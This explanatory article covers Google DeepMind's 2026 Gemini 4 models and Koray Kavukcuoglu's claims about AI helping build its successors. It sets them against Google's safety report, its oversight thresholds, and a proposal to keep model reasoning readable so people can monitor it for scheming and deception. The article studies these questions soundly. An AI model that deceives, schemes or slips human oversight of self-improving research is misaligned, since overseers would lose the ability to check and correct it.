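Argon scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous large model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) declared Google one of the top three laboratories again. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests how well a model carries out tasks at a computer's command line, Google's score rose from about 4% to 57%. On a test of factual knowledge, Argon answered 50% of questions correctly, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but it was much more likely to indicate when it lacked an answer, so the two models' overall scores on that test were almost the same,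 at 42 and 43.

Carbon's score of 59 looks like a smaller advance than it was because Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a harder version on 27 October. Argon scored only 50 on the new version, so Google had gained nine points in four weeks. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked the model first overall and second in coding, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

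This was less than twelve weeks after Kan and colleagues had put the odds at zero. Their forecast, on its most natural reading, was wrong. But the lead was short, and for most of it few people could use the model. At first Google gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders. On 10 November, it released the model to developers, businesses and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). By 17 November, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had overtaken it.

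Neon followed the next day and did not regain the lead. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed it third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 and one point ahead of Carbon. But it cost about 17% less per task than Carbon at full price and took 21 minutes instead of 36. It was also released to paying subscribers and developers without first being limited to selected users, and it replaced Argon in the Gemini app, according to Constantin's *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'* (2026).

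The progress in coding is perhaps the most telling, since the laboratory had been about six months behind there in the summer. These are the November results for coding agents, with each model working in its own company's programming tool:

| Model | Coding score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

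A one-point difference is too small to matter, but Neon matched Anthropic's models at roughly half the price or less. Carbon had also scored 59 in October, but Artificial Analysis seems to have rescaled the results since then, because its scores for Carbon and Opus 5.5 both fell by four points. The equal scores therefore probably don't mean that Google made no progress between Carbon and Neon.

### What Kavukcuoglu made of it

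Researchers on the Gemini team told Morris that they had pinned the SemiAnalysis report to their desks as motivation. They called for its withdrawal once Google was back at the top of the rankings. Kavukcuoglu said that such a report naturally affects people and that he enjoyed some friendly teasing. He was most enthusiastic about Neon. He said it had set daily usage records in Antigravity and the Gemini app, but he declined to give user numbers or market share.

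He played down the departures, telling Morris that moves by well-known researchers attract attention but are very common in AI. He said those who had left were close friends and he wished them well. He said the laboratory's strategy had not changed and its operations had not suffered. He also said it was still attracting impressive people from outside, and that its greatest strength was developing its own star researchers.

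The success of Gemini 4 is only limited evidence for this. Google was already training the new generation in July, while Dean and Vinyals were still there, and Shazeer had left only the month before. All three probably contributed to the models or to the research behind them. Any harm from their absence is more likely to show in the generation after Gemini 4.

Kavukcuoglu dates the start of the recovery even earlier. He credited AI systems that help to improve their successors, but he also said that the laboratory had not become good overnight. Six or seven months before the interview, he said, it had worked out which investments it needed and made the right bets, which then paid off one after another. That means April or May 2026, when Hassabis was still chief executive and all four co-leads were still at Google. In a meeting that April, Brin told hundreds of employees to move faster.

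If that is right, the August reshuffle did not cause the recovery. Kavukcuoglu can still claim a large share of the credit, because he was already in charge of model development when the laboratory made those bets. But he made them as Hassabis's deputy, with colleagues who have since left.

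## What has he said about AGI, self-improving AI and safety?

In November 2026, Kavukcuoglu said that AI systems are helping to build their own successors and that this helped Google catch up. It is probably his boldest public claim. In interviews over the previous eighteen months, he had also discussed AGI, but mostly alongside ways of making Gemini better and more useful.

### 2025: AGI and better products

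The podcast Big Technology interviewed him about the path to AGI while he was CTO. This was probably in late spring 2025, since they talked about Veo 3, a video generator that Google had launched in May. They discussed how much progress comes from scale, meaning larger models, more data and more chips, and how much comes from new techniques. They also talked about Deep Think, which gets better answers by using more computation on each question.

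They also discussed what a 10% improvement in a model's quality might make possible. Such a gain can have a larger effect on tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a ten-step task without error about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so about 90% of the time.

In November 2025, after the launch of Gemini 3, he appeared on a Google podcast in an episode titled "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI". According to Google's description, he and the host, Logan Kilpatrick, discussed benchmarks and what Gemini should concentrate on. They emphasized ordinary product problems: following instructions, calling tools (using outside programs such as a search engine) and working well in different languages and countries.

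The launch post for Gemini 3, which he signed with Hassabis and Pichai, called the model another big step towards AGI and described its safety evaluations as the most comprehensive for any Google model so far. Because three people signed the post, it is weak evidence of what he personally thinks.

### Trust as the sign of AGI

After Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind in August 2026, his interviews turned to AI that acts on its own. In The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*, filmed at an event in San Francisco, its founder Jessica Lessin talked to him about how Google was carrying out its AI strategy and when autonomous systems would arrive. Montti (2026), in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, covered an interview with the head of the laboratory, presumably Kavukcuoglu, about Gemini's move from answering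 questions to getting things done for its users.

He said more about AGI itself on 19 November 2026, as the guest on the Google DeepMind podcast episode "Is Gemini our path to AGI?" In *Deepmind*, a German summary, Schock (2026) reports him as saying that there will never be a benchmark for AGI, and that the sign of it will instead be whether people leave decisions to AI products.

He has a point about benchmarks, because a model can do well on a test and still be bad at the work it is meant to represent. But trust is also a poor measure of ability. People may hand decisions to a system that flatters them, or refuse to hand them to a better one because the law makes them liable for its mistakes. His criterion also ties AGI to the products he had been trying to speed up as chief AI architect, since a model that nobody outside the laboratory used could never meet it.

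In the same episode he said that the laboratory was moving away from separate teams for projects such as AlphaFold and nuclear fusion, towards one general approach for science and products. In August, some employees worried about the future of research unrelated to Gemini. At least some of that research now seems likely either to continue as work with Gemini or to stop. He also said that each generation of Gemini is a handmade one-off with no finished recipe behind it.

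### The Financial Times interview

The Financial Times published Morris's interview on 29 November. Google's models were doing well by then, but investors were nervous. In October, Alphabet had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day over its plans to spend $205 billion on AI that year.

Kavukcuoglu told Morris that leading in AI was Google's top priority and that reaching AGI first was its fixed long-term aim. He believed Google had the strongest research team and investment, and said he was completely certain it would set the standard at the frontier. The aim of reaching AGI first is awkward given his view that no benchmark will ever identify it, because several companies could claim to have succeeded and no test could settle the dispute.

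He attributed both the recent jump in the models' abilities and the faster releases to self-improvement. He also stressed that Google would not give up human oversight entirely. Morris attributes this to fear of losing control of a superintelligence, although that may be Morris's wording rather than Kavukcuoglu's.

A laboratory could meet this modest commitment by having engineers guide most of the work, as they do now, or by having a single manager approve each finished model. Kavukcuoglu seems not to have said which decisions he would always keep for people.

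### How AI helps to build AI

Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, lists the jobs that AI systems now share with researchers: designing a model's architecture, tuning its settings, generating training data and debugging. One round of recursive self-improvement might go like this:

1. An AI agent proposes a change to the next model, such as a different mix of training data.
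2. It writes the code and tries the change on a small model, because a full-size training run costs too much to repeat for every idea.
3. If the run fails, the agent looks for the bug. If it works, the agent compares the result with the old version.
4. The changes that help go into the next full-size model.
5. That model is better at all of these jobs, so in the next round it can do more of them or needs less help.

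People can take part at any step, and at Google they still do. On the November podcast, Kavukcuoglu said that agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, adds that the agents decide which experiments to run and manage the budgets for them, while their reasoning stays visible to humans. This is a real transfer of responsibility, because Google's teams compete fiercely for TPUs and a useless experiment uses up chips that a researcher wanted.

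The size of the transfer is unclear. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), Google has not disclosed the agents' share of the computing power or how much of the recent progress came from automating research. Kavukcuoglu said the lab was still far from a complete cycle, in which systems would develop successive generations without people.

Within ten days, he said both that full recursive self-improvement was far away and that self-improvement explained Google's recent gains. The statements are consistent if he meant AI doing all of the work in the first and AI helping with it in the second. Headlines about the Financial Times interview can easily obscure this distinction.

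On the same day as the podcast, his colleague Genewein (2026) published *What comes after AGI?*, an essay that describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, new technical paradigms, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement.

### Brin's push

Before Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory, Sergey Brin wanted Google to pursue self-improvement. One of Cai's sources said in August 2026 that Brin had used his implicit power as co-founder to steer resources towards areas including recursive self-improvement. Cai uses the term in its strong sense, to mean the point at which the technology can improve without human intervention. Two people also told Reuters that Brin had urged key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. Anthropic was pulling ahead at the time with a preview of its Claude Mythos model.

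Kavukcuoglu dates the investments behind the recovery to April or May 2026, which fits with Brin's address to the laboratory's staff in April. Self-improvement may well have been one of those investments, but Morris does not report what they were. If it was, Brin probably deserves some of the credit. But the claim about Brin's influence on resources comes from a single anonymous source, and Google declined to answer Cai's questions about his recent involvement.

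### What Google's safety report found

Seven weeks before the Financial Times interview, Google published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up its research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of the research are being automated but humans remain involved.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets the rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks, including those from models that can accelerate or automate AI research. One worry is that AI could advance too fast for human oversight and governance to respond. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google treated acceleration and automation as separate capabilities, each with its own critical capability level, a threshold that signals a serious increase in risk. Google acknowledges in the same report that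 the scenarios behind these thresholds are abstract and uncertain.

The figures on coding come from the Argon report by way of The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026):

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Production code written by AI | Over 75% |
| Code changes that were roughly three-quarters or more AI work, April 2026 | About 44% |
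| The same, September 2026 | 91% |
| Code changes that still needed repeated human guidance or contributions | About 88% |

The last two rows don't contradict each other because they measure different things. An engineer can correct an agent three times without writing any of the final code. If both figures cover the same set of changes, at least 79% of all changes were mostly AI work and still needed a person's help. Only about 12% did not need repeated help.

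### Can both accounts be true?

They can, if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI now does a large part of the work. Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount. Suppose one round of research takes ten weeks, three for writing code and seven for waiting on training runs, studying the results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, the round still takes eight weeks, and even instant coding would only cut it to seven.

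AI could also be essential to progress without making it any faster than before, because the easy improvements tend to come first and later ones take more work. If the previous model took six months to develop and the next would take twelve with the old methods, AI that makes the researchers twice as fast would cut the next one to six months as well. Progress would then stay steady, although it would have slowed without AI. In that case, Kavukcuoglu could be right to call self-improvement a major factor in the gains even if the safety report is also right that progress has not accelerated.

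But he also told Morris that self-improvement explained the faster pace of releases, and that claim is harder to reconcile with the report. The share of code changes made mostly by AI doubled between April and September. If that had greatly sped up the research, the report should have shown a significant acceleration, unless the effect takes longer than a few months to appear.

The report is about Argon, though, and he may have been thinking of Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which came out after the report. AI agents may have contributed more to those models. Still, four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research, because the models belong to one generation and presumably share much of their underlying work. A company can also release more often by dividing its work into smaller releases.

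Both accounts come from Google, and each suited its occasion. An executive trying to win back users and reassure investors has reason to talk up self-improvement, while a company writing a safety report has reason to play it down, because strong acceleration would bring the model closer to a threshold that calls for more safeguards. The report deserves more weight because it gives measurements and describes how Google made its assessment, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figures for how much self-improvement had contributed.

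### His part in safety decisions

Kavukcuoglu announced Argon in September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google at first limited it to security experts and selected partners. The announcement came two days after President Trump gathered AI executives to sign a joint safety agreement, גינזבורג (2026) reported for the Israeli news site ynet, in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*. When the model went on general release two weeks after the announcement, two of Kavukcuoglu's colleagues wrote the accompanying post on its safety and security (Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

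Since he has the final say on major decisions, he presumably approves the release of each flagship model and could hold one back. His role under the Frontier Safety Framework is less clear. He might weigh the risk assessments himself or mostly accept what the safety staff recommend.

Hassabis's emphasis is different. In his August message, he told staff that AGI felt close at hand and that it was critical to "collectively get the next steps right" so that it goes well for humanity (Pichai and Hassabis). Three months later, Kavukcuoglu talked about leading and getting to AGI first. The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because Hassabis was explaining why he wanted time for the big picture, and he also said in that message that Google had all the ingredients to lead. Kavukcuoglu was answering a financial newspaper's questions about a race that Google had recently been losing.

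Pichai gave Hassabis the job of shaping the future of AGI and Kavukcuoglu the job of building the models. The DeepMind Institute publishes the laboratory's essays on AGI. In its introduction, Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika call for urgent thinking across disciplines about what AGI will mean for humanity. In another of its essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers must keep an AI's written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Kavukcuoglu's remark that the research agents' reasoning stays visible applies the same idea to his own laboratory, and is his most concrete known statement about safety.

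He seems to have said little in public about how likely an AI catastrophe is, what governments should require of AI companies, or what test result would make him stop a release. This may be because interviewers put such questions to Hassabis instead. His relative silence is not evidence that he is unconcerned or that he shares Hassabis's views.
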